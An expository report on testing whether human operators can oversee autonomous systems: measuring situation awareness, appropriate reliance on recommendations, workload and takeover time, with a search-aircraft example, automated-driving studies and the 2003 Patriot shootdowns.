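The signals contained some information about the scores. When the researchers shuffled the scores so that they no longer matched the signals, the predictions were less accurate in all 50 shuffles. Comprehension, the level closest to orienting, was the hardest to predict, and how well it could be predicted depended heavily on the type of model. Smith and colleagues say the predictions may not yet be useful for intervening during real operations.

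The scores they were predicting were also imprecise. On yes-or-no questions, someone who knows nothing will get about half right by guessing. Participants averaged 4.87 out of 6, or 81%, which suggests that they knew about 62% of the answers and guessed the rest. To reduce noise, the researchers averaged each person's scores over three successive trials. Neighbouring averages therefore share some answers, which may have made the held-back scores easier to predict. Shuffling the scores would not reveal this, because it separates the overlapping averages.

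A more serious problem is that the models predict poorly for people they weren't trained on. In the main study, every participant contributed data to both training and testing. When Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Generalizing Predictive Models of Situation Awareness to Unseen Participants*, tested the models on people left out of training entirely, the average error rose from 0.74 to 1.01 standard deviations for perception, from 0.76 to 1.06 for comprehension and from 0.69 to 0.92 for projection. Guessing the average score would give an error of about 0.80 if scores follow a bell curve, so the models appear to have been less accurate than that for new operators. Adding information about the operator's background improved the predictions, but a test team would still do best to collect training data from each operator it wanted to monitor.

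Festa and colleagues used the same kind of task and found some independent support for EEG. An EEG measure of engagement predicted SAGAT scores even after they controlled for workload, task difficulty and performance. Blood oxygen in the brain did not correlate with awareness. EEG also distinguished, with 76% accuracy, people performing the tasks from people only monitoring them. This might help testers spot an operator who has started watching passively, but it doesn't show what she has misunderstood.

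### Measuring awareness in operational tests

Testers can easily freeze a simulation, but they usually can't freeze an operational test with real aircraft in the air. Green and colleagues, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, say that current tests rely mainly on questionnaires, which they consider inadequate. They say an established questionnaire may be enough for a system that might affect awareness but wasn't designed to improve it. If the system is meant to improve awareness, as most command-and-control and surveillance systems are, they recommend using objective measures and comparing the new system with the old one. That recommendation applies to the search aircraft, which is a surveillance system.

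To get those objective measures, Green and colleagues suggest adding an excursion, a small test within the larger one. It lasts less than a day, involves only some of the operators and follows a more tightly controlled mission, so testers know the true situation and can pause it to ask questions. For the search aircraft, a team might run the full exercise without interruption and then spend an afternoon in a simulator with four of the operators. They would get SAGAT scores, though from a calmer setting than the real search.

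They also suggest using reports that crews already have to make. Commanders specify essential elements of information, the facts they most need from the field, and testers can compare the crew's answers with the truth. Suppose the coordination centre needs 20 facts during a search, and the operator reports 16 of them, 14 correctly. She has reported 80% of the 20 facts and got 70% of the 20 right. Testers would also record how long each report took.

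This preserves realism, because answering the coordination centre is part of the operator's job. Green and colleagues stress that the method is preliminary and that nobody has validated it. How well it measures awareness also depends on what the centre asks. The operator can answer "How much fuel is left?" by reading out a number, but she needs to understand the situation to answer "Can the aircraft stay over the survivor until the lifeboat arrives?" Testers can have the centre ask more questions like the second, as long as a real centre would ask them too.

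## Decide: does the operator rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong?

An operator can understand a situation well and still approve a bad recommendation. In the search example, her approval improves the search only if she tends to accept a diversion when the software has found a person and reject it when the software has found a plastic drum. Researchers call this appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

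### Trust and reliance

Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Testers have to ask operators about their trust, but they can observe reliance, which is what the operator does with the system's output. Reliance doesn't always match trust, since an operator who distrusts the software may still approve every diversion because she has no time to check, and one who trusts it may inspect every image because her orders require it.

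Most trust scales ask people how much they agree with a set of statements. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used seven, including "Artificial intelligence is exciting" and "I find artificial intelligence sinister". These measure a general attitude to AI. A team testing the search aircraft would learn more by asking whether the operator would depend on this software in a rough sea, and by asking again after she has seen it make mistakes.

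Trust scores are most useful for predicting whether people will use a system at all. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report on a 2021 workshop at the University of Maryland, describes automated tools for planning air operations that the intended users never adopted. Anecdotally, one of the main reasons was that operators did not understand or trust the plans. The report also separates trust from trustworthiness, which is how reliable and predictable the system is, so a rise in trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy.

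### The reliance table

To measure reliance, testers need to know whether each recommendation was right and whether the operator accepted it. Suppose the search software makes 100 recommendations in a test, and 80 of them are right:

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Software is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

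Two rates describe her mistakes:

- **Over-reliance** is the share of wrong recommendations that she accepts: 12 ÷ 20 = 60%.
- **Under-reliance** is the share of right recommendations that she rejects: 4 ÷ 80 = 5%.

Her overall acceptance rate, 88%, doesn't show how often she accepted the software's recommendations when they were right or overruled them when they were wrong. She accepted a wrong recommendation in 12 of 100 trials. Reporting this only as 12% of all trials, rather than as a share of the trials in which the software was wrong, would make her look like a fairly effective safeguard, although she missed most of its errors.

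If every rejection of a wrong recommendation counts as a correct outcome, the total is 76 + 8 = 84. Another way to reach it is to start with the software's own score, subtract the right recommendations she rejected and add the wrong ones she corrected:

80 − 4 + 8 = 84

Her involvement therefore produced four more correct outcomes than accepting every recommendation would have. This assumes that every justified rejection leads to a correct outcome, which is true when the only choice is whether to divert, because staying on course is the right response to a plastic drum. The assumption can fail when there are more options. If the software recommends which of four sectors to search next, the operator may reject a bad sector and choose another bad one. If she chose well in only four of her eight justified rejections, the total would fall to 80, the same as if she had accepted every recommendation.

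Telling her to be more sceptical would not necessarily help. Suppose she then rejected 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations but also 20 of the 80 right ones. Her over-reliance would fall to 20%, but her under-reliance would rise to 25%, and she would make 80 − 20 + 16 = 76 correct decisions. Whether that is worse depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. In this search, missing a survivor is worse than wasting fuel, but for a system that recommends targets, accepting a wrong recommendation could kill the wrong people. Testers should agree on how serious each kind of mistake is before they compare two designs by total score.

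### What would the operator have decided alone?

The table records agreement, and agreement is not always reliance. If the operator recognises a lifejacket at once and the software also labels it as a person, she would have approved the diversion without the label. To separate the two, many experiments ask for a decision before showing the recommendation and another one afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes:

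| First decision | Recommendation | Person switches | Person keeps first decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |

The method leaves out trials in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the advice influenced the person. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) likewise measures reliance only where the person's first decision differed from the AI's.

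In the search example, the operator accepted 12 wrong recommendations. If she had already mistaken the debris for a person in five of those trials, the software misled her in at most seven. Practice with images of debris might prevent the five errors. Preventing the other seven would require a change to the display or to her training on the software's limits.

Asking for a first decision also changes the task. It takes time, makes the operator study the image, and may make her reluctant to change her answer. On a real search, she gets the software's alert before she has seen anything. Testers can instead have comparable operators judge the same images without the software. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies measure only whether the person and AI together outperform the person alone, instead of measuring the two reliance rates.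 That shows whether the software helps, but not how many of its errors the operator would catch.

### When the software makes too few errors

A test can measure over-reliance only if the system makes mistakes during it. If the software gets 98 of 100 recommendations right, the operator sees two wrong ones, and her measured over-reliance can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even if she rejects both, her true rate could plausibly be as high as 84%. With the 20 errors in the example above, 12 acceptances are still compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. At 98% accuracy, a team would need about 1,000 recommendations to collect 20 errors.

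The total score doesn't help either, because an operator who approved everything without looking would get 98 outcomes right, and so would one who caught both errors but wrongly rejected two good recommendations.

Testers can add wrong recommendations to the test, preferably ones the software has actually made. But if they add many, the operator will notice that the software is unreliable and check it more carefully than she would in service. In a review of earlier research, Lyell and Coiera found that over-reliance and poor monitoring were both more common when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. One compromise is to test many operators and show each only one or two errors, late in a long run of good recommendations. With 60 operators and two errors each, the team would have 120 chances to observe over-reliance, although it would learn little about any individual.

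### Automation bias in a timed task

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can produce two kinds of error. The search operator makes an error of commission if she approves a diversion to a plastic drum because the software labelled it a person. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a swimmer in the live video because no alert appeared. The reliance table contains only errors of commission, because without an alert she has nothing to accept or reject. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice even when the evidence favours it.

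Relying on a system when it is wrong and overruling it when it is right can both be deadly. According to Horowitz and Kahn, errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. They also blame an organisational practice of defaulting to the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988 as an example of aversion. By its account, the ship's combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

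Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries follow advice when identifying aircraft. Respondents learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, after giving an answer, they received a recommendation attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

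Respondents changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 19% for people least familiar with AI, 29% for those moderately familiar and 22% for those most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

The curve is limited evidence about automation bias because it counts every change of answer, including changes that followed good advice. Respondents also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by following advice.

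The experiment is also a limited test of time pressure. In the harder rounds, people had less time and the aircraft were more heavily obscured, so either change could have caused the three-point rise in switching. The researchers describe a deadline for identifying the aircraft but none for deciding whether to follow the advice, the decision that an operator with a veto has to make quickly.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. They analysed the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the advice against the picture. Using a statistical model, they estimated that when the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it and the survey group had an 18.2% chance. The paper also gives 3.9% and 9.0% for the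 same behaviour. These figures are lower because the denominator includes rounds in which the advice was right.

Trust scores would not have revealed this difference. The cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person's trust score also did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better judgement, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%. The difference in judgement remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but the cadets also took the survey three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar.

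The paper also reports that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of all the rounds analysed, or roughly nine in ten rounds with right advice, but testers should treat this result with caution. Kahn and colleagues say that they counted only advice that contradicted a respondent's first answer. Yet the 516 cadet rounds they analysed nearly match the number of easier rounds with AI advice of any kind (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions ≈ 524). If the analysis included rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed, many of these "rejections" came from cadets whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it.

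### Workload and empty approval

An operator may approve a bad recommendation because she is too busy to check it. Wojton and colleagues define workload as the share of an operator's physical or mental resources that she needs to meet the demands of the task. The best-known measure is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six scales that operators usually fill in after a task. In the original version, they also compare the scales in pairs and choose which of each pair contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, and the number of times the operator chooses a scale becomes its weight. Here are invented ratings from a busy search:

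| Scale | Rating (0–100) | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| Performance (0 = perfect, 100 = failure) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Total | – | 15 | 1,110 |

Her weighted score is 1,110 ÷ 15 = 74. Many teams skip the comparisons and take a simple average, which here would be 58, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Designers often learn more from the separate ratings than from the total. In this case, the ratings show that the operator had too little time, which a lighter control stick would not fix.

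A rating at the end of a mission can also hide a short peak in workload. If 50 quiet minutes surround two frantic ones, the operator has to decide which to rate. Testers can ask for ratings during the mission with a single-question scale, but each question interrupts the operator.

A secondary task measures the operator's spare capacity without relying on her opinion. She might press a button whenever she hears a tone, after being told to put the search first. If she responds in 0.6 seconds while the aircraft is in transit but takes 1.5 seconds while she judges an image, judging images leaves her less attention for anything else. The tones add work, and some operators will neglect the search to answer them. Radio calls that she already has to answer are a more natural secondary task, as long as the test team controls when they arrive.

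High workload makes an operator's approval meaningless if she has no time to check the system's proposals. Suppose she needs 30 seconds to judge an image properly and 15 proposals arrive in five minutes. She can check at most ten, so at least five will go unanswered or be answered without a proper check. ARLIS reports that operators' workload often rises when autonomous systems are introduced, partly because operators are given extra tasks that others assume they now have time for.

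Low workload can have the same effect. If one proposal arrives every hour and the last 50 were right, the operator may be less vigilant and approve the next one out of habit. People who supervise software agents may likewise approve one request after another.

An operator may approve a proposal within two seconds because she is rushed or because she approves out of habit, and the log looks the same either way. Testers can distinguish the two by measuring workload and placing wrong recommendations in both busy and quiet periods. If she accepted 12 of 20 wrong recommendations, for example, she might have accepted nine of the ten shown in busy periods and three of the ten shown in quiet ones. She would then need fewer proposals at once more than she would need training on when to trust the system.

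### The US Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has compared military staff with AI on planning tasks that normally take many minutes. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) bring software developers together for about two weeks with battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation.

In the second sprint, in summer 2025, six industry teams and one military team built tools to match weapons to targets. Developers first watched crews work without AI, and the final demonstrations compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as the human-only teams, and was about as accurate as they were.

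The third sprint, in September 2025, involved operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. They worked on courses of action, which are sequences of steps for carrying out a commander's intent. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account, gives these initial results:

| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
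| Share viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% (best systems) |

These large differences are good evidence that software can generate plans quickly, but weaker evidence about the quality of those plans, because the table compares typical human performance with the best AI systems. Weather was only partly included, and people announced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The account omits the number of participants and how much the results varied.

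To fill in a reliance table, testers would need to know how many wrong recommendations the crews received and how many of those they accepted, and neither account provides these numbers. If 97% of a system's plans are valid, the test would include too few errors, as with the search software that is right 98 times out of 100. One participant said that she came to trust the AI more because it gave her a solid starting point, with some of its outputs "about 80% solutions". Her comment describes her attitude but doesn't show whether she would have noticed a dangerous flaw in the other 20%.

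The software can also generate options faster than an operator can review them. In the second sprint, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review the options for a single problem. In practice, the software has to shorten the list, and the operator's choice depends on how well it does so.

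Later trials have added little public data. The Air Force held a larger experiment, called MASH, in May 2026. Its director said that analysis was still under way but early trends showed much faster decisions (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH experiment*, an official account of a more recent sprint, quotes a research lead who said a well-designed team can free up an operator's "cognitive resources", but it gives no workload scores. Researchers also collected workload data in the second sprint, and publishing it would help show whether faster planning gives operators more time to think or just more plans to approve.

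### Do people and AI make better decisions together?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together, all published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

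People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. That shortfall was 0.27 in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as an operator does when approving or rejecting a recommendation.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns:

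| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The reliance table shows how this can happen. For every 100 hotel reviews, people replaced a right AI answer with a wrong one four more times than they corrected a wrong one. With the birds, corrections outnumbered these mistakes by 17. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

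Very accurate software leaves the operator few errors to correct, so an average score could make her look like a burden even when she is a useful safeguard. She may be there to catch the rare error that would kill someone, but these comparisons generally give that error no more weight than any other.

Later work supports the main finding, though the trend is somewhat uncertain. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the loss again in an almost entirely different set of studies, on generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than either the people alone or the AI alone,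 whichever was better.

The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the idea of giving the operator the judgements she makes best instead of asking her to approve everything. The finding is exploratory, though, because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

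Neither analysis reports separate results for decisions with a deadline. A person who can spot a misidentified bird when given time may not manage it in seven seconds, so the gains from skilled people could shrink under time pressure. The DASH results suggest that crews who edit the best software's plans could make them worse on average, if that software really produces twice as large a share of valid plans as people do. To find out, the Air Force would have to compare the crews' final choices with the software's first choice and with the plans of unaided crews, using the same time limit for all three.

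## Act: can the operator take control in time?

An operator who has made the right decision still has to get the machine to carry it out. She can give it a command, correct an earlier command, veto an action before it starts, stop one already under way, or take over the controls. Testers need a separate success criterion for each, because an operator who can veto a descent in two seconds may need half a minute to take over and fly the aircraft out of one.

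| Action | Search-aircraft example | It succeeds if | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Approve a diversion | The aircraft does what she meant, in time to be useful | Her goal; command sent, received and carried out; the result |
| Correction | Replace a wrong map position | The aircraft drops the old command before it does harm | Both commands; which one the aircraft is following; when she noticed the mistake |
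| Veto | Reject a descent during a ten-second countdown | The descent never begins | Start of the countdown on her screen; veto sent and received; any movement |
| Stop | Abort a descent | The aircraft reaches a safe state and stays there | Time from the command to the safe state; any restart |
| Takeover | Fly the aircraft by hand | She has stable control and understands the situation, and the software has let go | Who has control; first input; return to steady flight; her answers about the situation |

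A log can show that the aircraft carried out a command without showing that it did what the operator meant. Suppose the operator presses "hold" to keep the aircraft circling over a shape in the water, but in this software "hold" means "keep the current heading". The aircraft carries out the command within a second and flies away from a possible survivor.

Testers can catch this by giving her a goal, such as keeping the shape in view, and checking whether the aircraft achieves it. If she sends 50 commands, the aircraft might carry out 48 as sent but achieve her goal only 41 times. Two of the nine failures are technical, and the other seven happen because the command doesn't do what she expected. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing requires testers to measure how often a system performs unintended tasks and how quickly it responds to users.

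Before testing a stop command, the team has to define the safe state. An aircraft that cuts its engine will fall into the sea, so the safe state might be circling at 150 metres, clear of the helicopter's route. An operator who aborts 12 seconds before the two paths cross has a time margin of 4.5 seconds if the command takes 1.5 seconds to arrive and the climb takes 6. Testers should keep recording after the aircraft reaches the safe state, because some software starts again by itself, as it did on the Boeing 737 MAX when pilots stopped correcting.

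### Changes of role, and what happens when nobody answers

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends a different emphasis for each operator role. When a person must approve each action, testers focus on whether the interface supports an informed choice. When a person monitors the system, testers focus on whether the system detects anomalies and raises an alert, and whether the person responds effectively. When nobody oversees the system, testers focus on whether it stays within the intent of its commands without help.

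A system can pass all three tests and still fail while changing from one role to another. Suppose the search aircraft's camera fogs up during a descent and the software asks the operator to take over. The team should run at least these cases:

- She accepts at once and flies the aircraft.
- She moves the controls without pressing "accept".
- She accepts, then hands control back before the camera has cleared.
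- The radio link fails after she accepts but before the software lets go.
- She accepts just as the software gives up waiting and begins to climb.
- She never answers.

In every case, testers compare who has control according to the software with who the operator thinks has it. Exactly one of the two should be steering at any time. Before the XQ-58A flew under the software's control, the process analysis found that some handoff procedures were ambiguous.

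If the operator doesn't answer, the aircraft has to make itself safe, so the team needs to work out how long it can wait. If its path will cross a helicopter's in 40 seconds, climbing clear takes 12 seconds, and the team wants 5 seconds in reserve, the software must start the climb within 40 − 12 − 5 = 23 seconds. Testers should try answers at 20, 23 and 26 seconds, as well as no answer, because a late answer could interrupt the climb. They can do this safely with a simulated helicopter.

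Some programmes use runtime assurance as the fallback: simpler, more predictable software that monitors the main system and can override it. It works even if the operator is asleep, but someone has to define the limits at which it intervenes, which the guidebook calls a significant challenge. The override also needs its own tests.

### When the machine is faster than the person watching it

Suppose the aircraft's software revises its course ten times a second. The operator needs 3 seconds to notice a bad turn, decide to intervene and press a button, and the command takes another half second to arrive. By then the software has revised the course 35 more times, and at 30 metres per second the aircraft has flown 105 metres. If there is an obstacle 80 metres along that path, even a perfectly attentive operator can't prevent the collision.

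The speed of an autonomous system's cycle is a problem only if harm can follow just as quickly. Autopilots adjust an aircraft's controls faster than a pilot could check, but a gradual drift off course at high altitude leaves the pilot time to intervene. Testers should compare the time an operator needs to intervene with the time until the harm becomes irreversible.

Testers can also measure directly whether the operator makes a difference. In a simulator, they run the same failures with the operator's controls connected and with them secretly disconnected. If fast failures cause 18 collisions in 40 trials with the controls connected and 19 in 40 without, her supervision makes almost no difference. If slow failures cause 3 collisions with the controls connected and 19 without, she is a useful safeguard against slow failures.

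Long quiet periods make it harder for operators to take control in time. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, quotes an Army general who described an air defence crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years, thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a machine reliably. He writes that an inadequately trained crew results in a "de facto fully automated system", regardless of the rules on human control.

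Where a person can't respond fast enough, designers can move the human decision earlier. The search operator could set a minimum altitude and a no-fly zone around the helicopter before the mission, when she has time to think. Testers would then check whether she sets sensible limits and whether the aircraft stays within them.

### How long drivers take to resume control

Researchers have studied takeover most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the car's request, or from the event itself if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

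The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Comparisons within the same study show what made the difference:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
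| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Request to take over instead of no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound instead of a visual request alone | −1.41 s (few studies) |

The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the collision or other limit the car is approaching. Drivers who had more time used more of it, for instance to check their mirrors or adjust their position. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating a short takeover time as a design goal, because drivers respond fastest when the situation is already dangerous.

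Drivers who face another failure within an hour of their first respond about a second faster than drivers who have never faced one, and most of the studies tested the same people in several conditions. Because of this practice effect, a team that wants to know how owners will cope with their first real failure should report the first takeover separately.

The 2.72-second average is also probably too low because the studies left out drivers who didn't react at all, which is the censoring error described earlier. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, where a crash hurts nobody, and this could make drivers respond either faster or slower than they would on the road. The averages also provide little information about the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues decline to derive a safe time budget from their data. Two earlier reviews that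 they summarise did suggest figures. Radlmayr and Bengler (2015) considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and Walch and colleagues (2017) thought 10 seconds seemed adequate.

All these figures depend on the driver realising that something is wrong. In the study of repeated urban drives, most drivers intervened late when a previously reliable car failed. A driver's reaction to a loud request is a very poor guide to how the same driver would handle a failure that the car hasn't detected.

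### From touching the controls to regaining control

Many studies count a takeover as complete when the driver turns the wheel by 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal 10% of the way. A startled driver can do either without knowing what is in the next lane. Here is an invented log of one takeover with a 7-second budget:

| Seconds after the request | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Driver looks at the road |
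| 1.5 | Hands are on the wheel |
| 2.4 | Wheel turns more than 2 degrees |
| 7.0 | Car reaches the obstacle |
| 9.0 | Car stops weaving more than it does when she drives normally |

The driver was still weaving when she reached the obstacle, even though by the usual measure she had taken over in 2.4 seconds, with 4.6 seconds to spare. To measure when drivers regain stable control, testers first record how much each one weaves in ordinary driving. They then find the moment after which the driver stays within that range for a set period, such as ten seconds.

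Testers need to measure drivers' awareness separately. They can freeze the simulator at different delays after the takeover request, using different drivers for each delay, and ask which vehicles are nearby. If 40% of drivers know about the car in their blind spot after 4 seconds and 90% know after 12, a driver who changes lanes at 4 seconds probably doesn't know whether the lane is clear.

Drivers respond faster when the time budget is shorter, but they control the car less well. Eriksson and Stanton's 2017 review, also summarised by Zhang and colleagues, gives the average takeover time for the four most common budgets. The last column below shows the constant deceleration needed to stop before hitting a stationary obstacle, calculated as speed ÷ (2 × time left). It assumes that the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and that the driver starts to brake at the moment of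 takeover.

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s | 3.8 m/s² |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s | 4.5 m/s² |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s | 7.7 m/s² |
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s | 8.1 m/s² |

Drivers given 3 seconds to take control respond almost two seconds sooner than those given 7, but they have to brake more than twice as hard, close to the car's limit on a dry road. The averages come from different experiments, so the table shows the general pattern but can't be used to predict how a particular driver will brake.

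Experiments that recorded drivers' actions support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues cite several in which drivers with a short time budget or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but hazardously, braking or steering severely. Radlmayr and Bengler found that drivers with longer time budgets took over more slowly but better. These results are hard to combine because researchers still have no standard measures of takeover quality. Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing the maximum acceleration, minimum time to collision and response time for each takeover.

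### The Patriot losses of 2003

Missile defence is a harder case than driving because the operator may have a minute or less, and either firing wrongly or failing to fire can kill people. Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

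According to Hawley, the engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many friendly aircraft and identification is much harder. The Army at first advised against using the automatic mode, but became more confident in it after Patriot engaged Iraqi missiles in 1991.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people:

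| | British Tornado | US Navy F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system reported | A missile of the kind that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery | A ballistic missile |
| What had happened | The aircraft was descending towards its base | Radar interference had created a false track |
| What the operators did | Fired in self-defence | Ordered launchers to "ready" |
| Time to decide | About one minute | Hawley gives no figure |
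| What might have prevented the loss | Waiting for the aircraft's path to change | Leaving the launchers on standby, or aborting the interceptor |

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have passed a test of response time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the crew followed their rules of engagement and had about a minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to impact, but that includes the interceptor's flight. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

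They also had little information they could use to question it. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The Tornado didn't answer the electronic challenge used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. A second, unencrypted set of codes might have identified it, but the battery hadn't loaded them.

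The system shot down the F/A-18 while correctly carrying out a command. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had put launchers on standby to get a second look before the system could fire. When the false track appeared, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

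The safeguard added after the first loss had given an ordinary word a new meaning that could get people killed. A log of this event would show only a valid order, a prompt response and a successful launch. A test of role changes could have exposed the danger beforehand by giving the same order in each mode and asking the director what he expected to happen.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification of the Tornado to the failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Ministry of Defence agreed that this contributed, but also listed the battery's isolation, the crew's training, the rules of engagement, the routing of aircraft and classification criteria broad enough to cover anti-radar missiles from anywhere in the world. After the F/A-18 loss, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had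 not aborted the interceptor. Hawley thinks this recommendation was based on hindsight. He doubts that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft, and says both crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the whole campaign and blamed unreliable identification equipment, poor sharing of information between air defence systems, and a largely automatic operating style suited to heavy missile attacks. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, almost certainly with success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days.

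The problem was hard to find by testing because the losses were rare relative to the number of flights. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, and at that rate a test with 1,000 friendly flights would have had only a 5% chance of producing even one. Yet those losses accounted for two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%. Testers who want to know whether operators will stop a wrong engagement have to create false tracks on purpose.

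The board recommended more operator oversight and control, but this can delay firing. After the second loss, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done. Hawley also accepts that a mass missile attack would overwhelm operators who tried to approve every shot.

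### Usability, training and skills that fade

An operator may intervene slowly or wrongly because the controls are confusing, because nobody taught her what to do, or because she has forgotten. Testers can begin to separate these causes by repeating the failed task without time pressure. If she knows she should abort but can't find the button, the controls are at fault. If she doesn't know she should abort, testers can check whether she knew at the end of her training.

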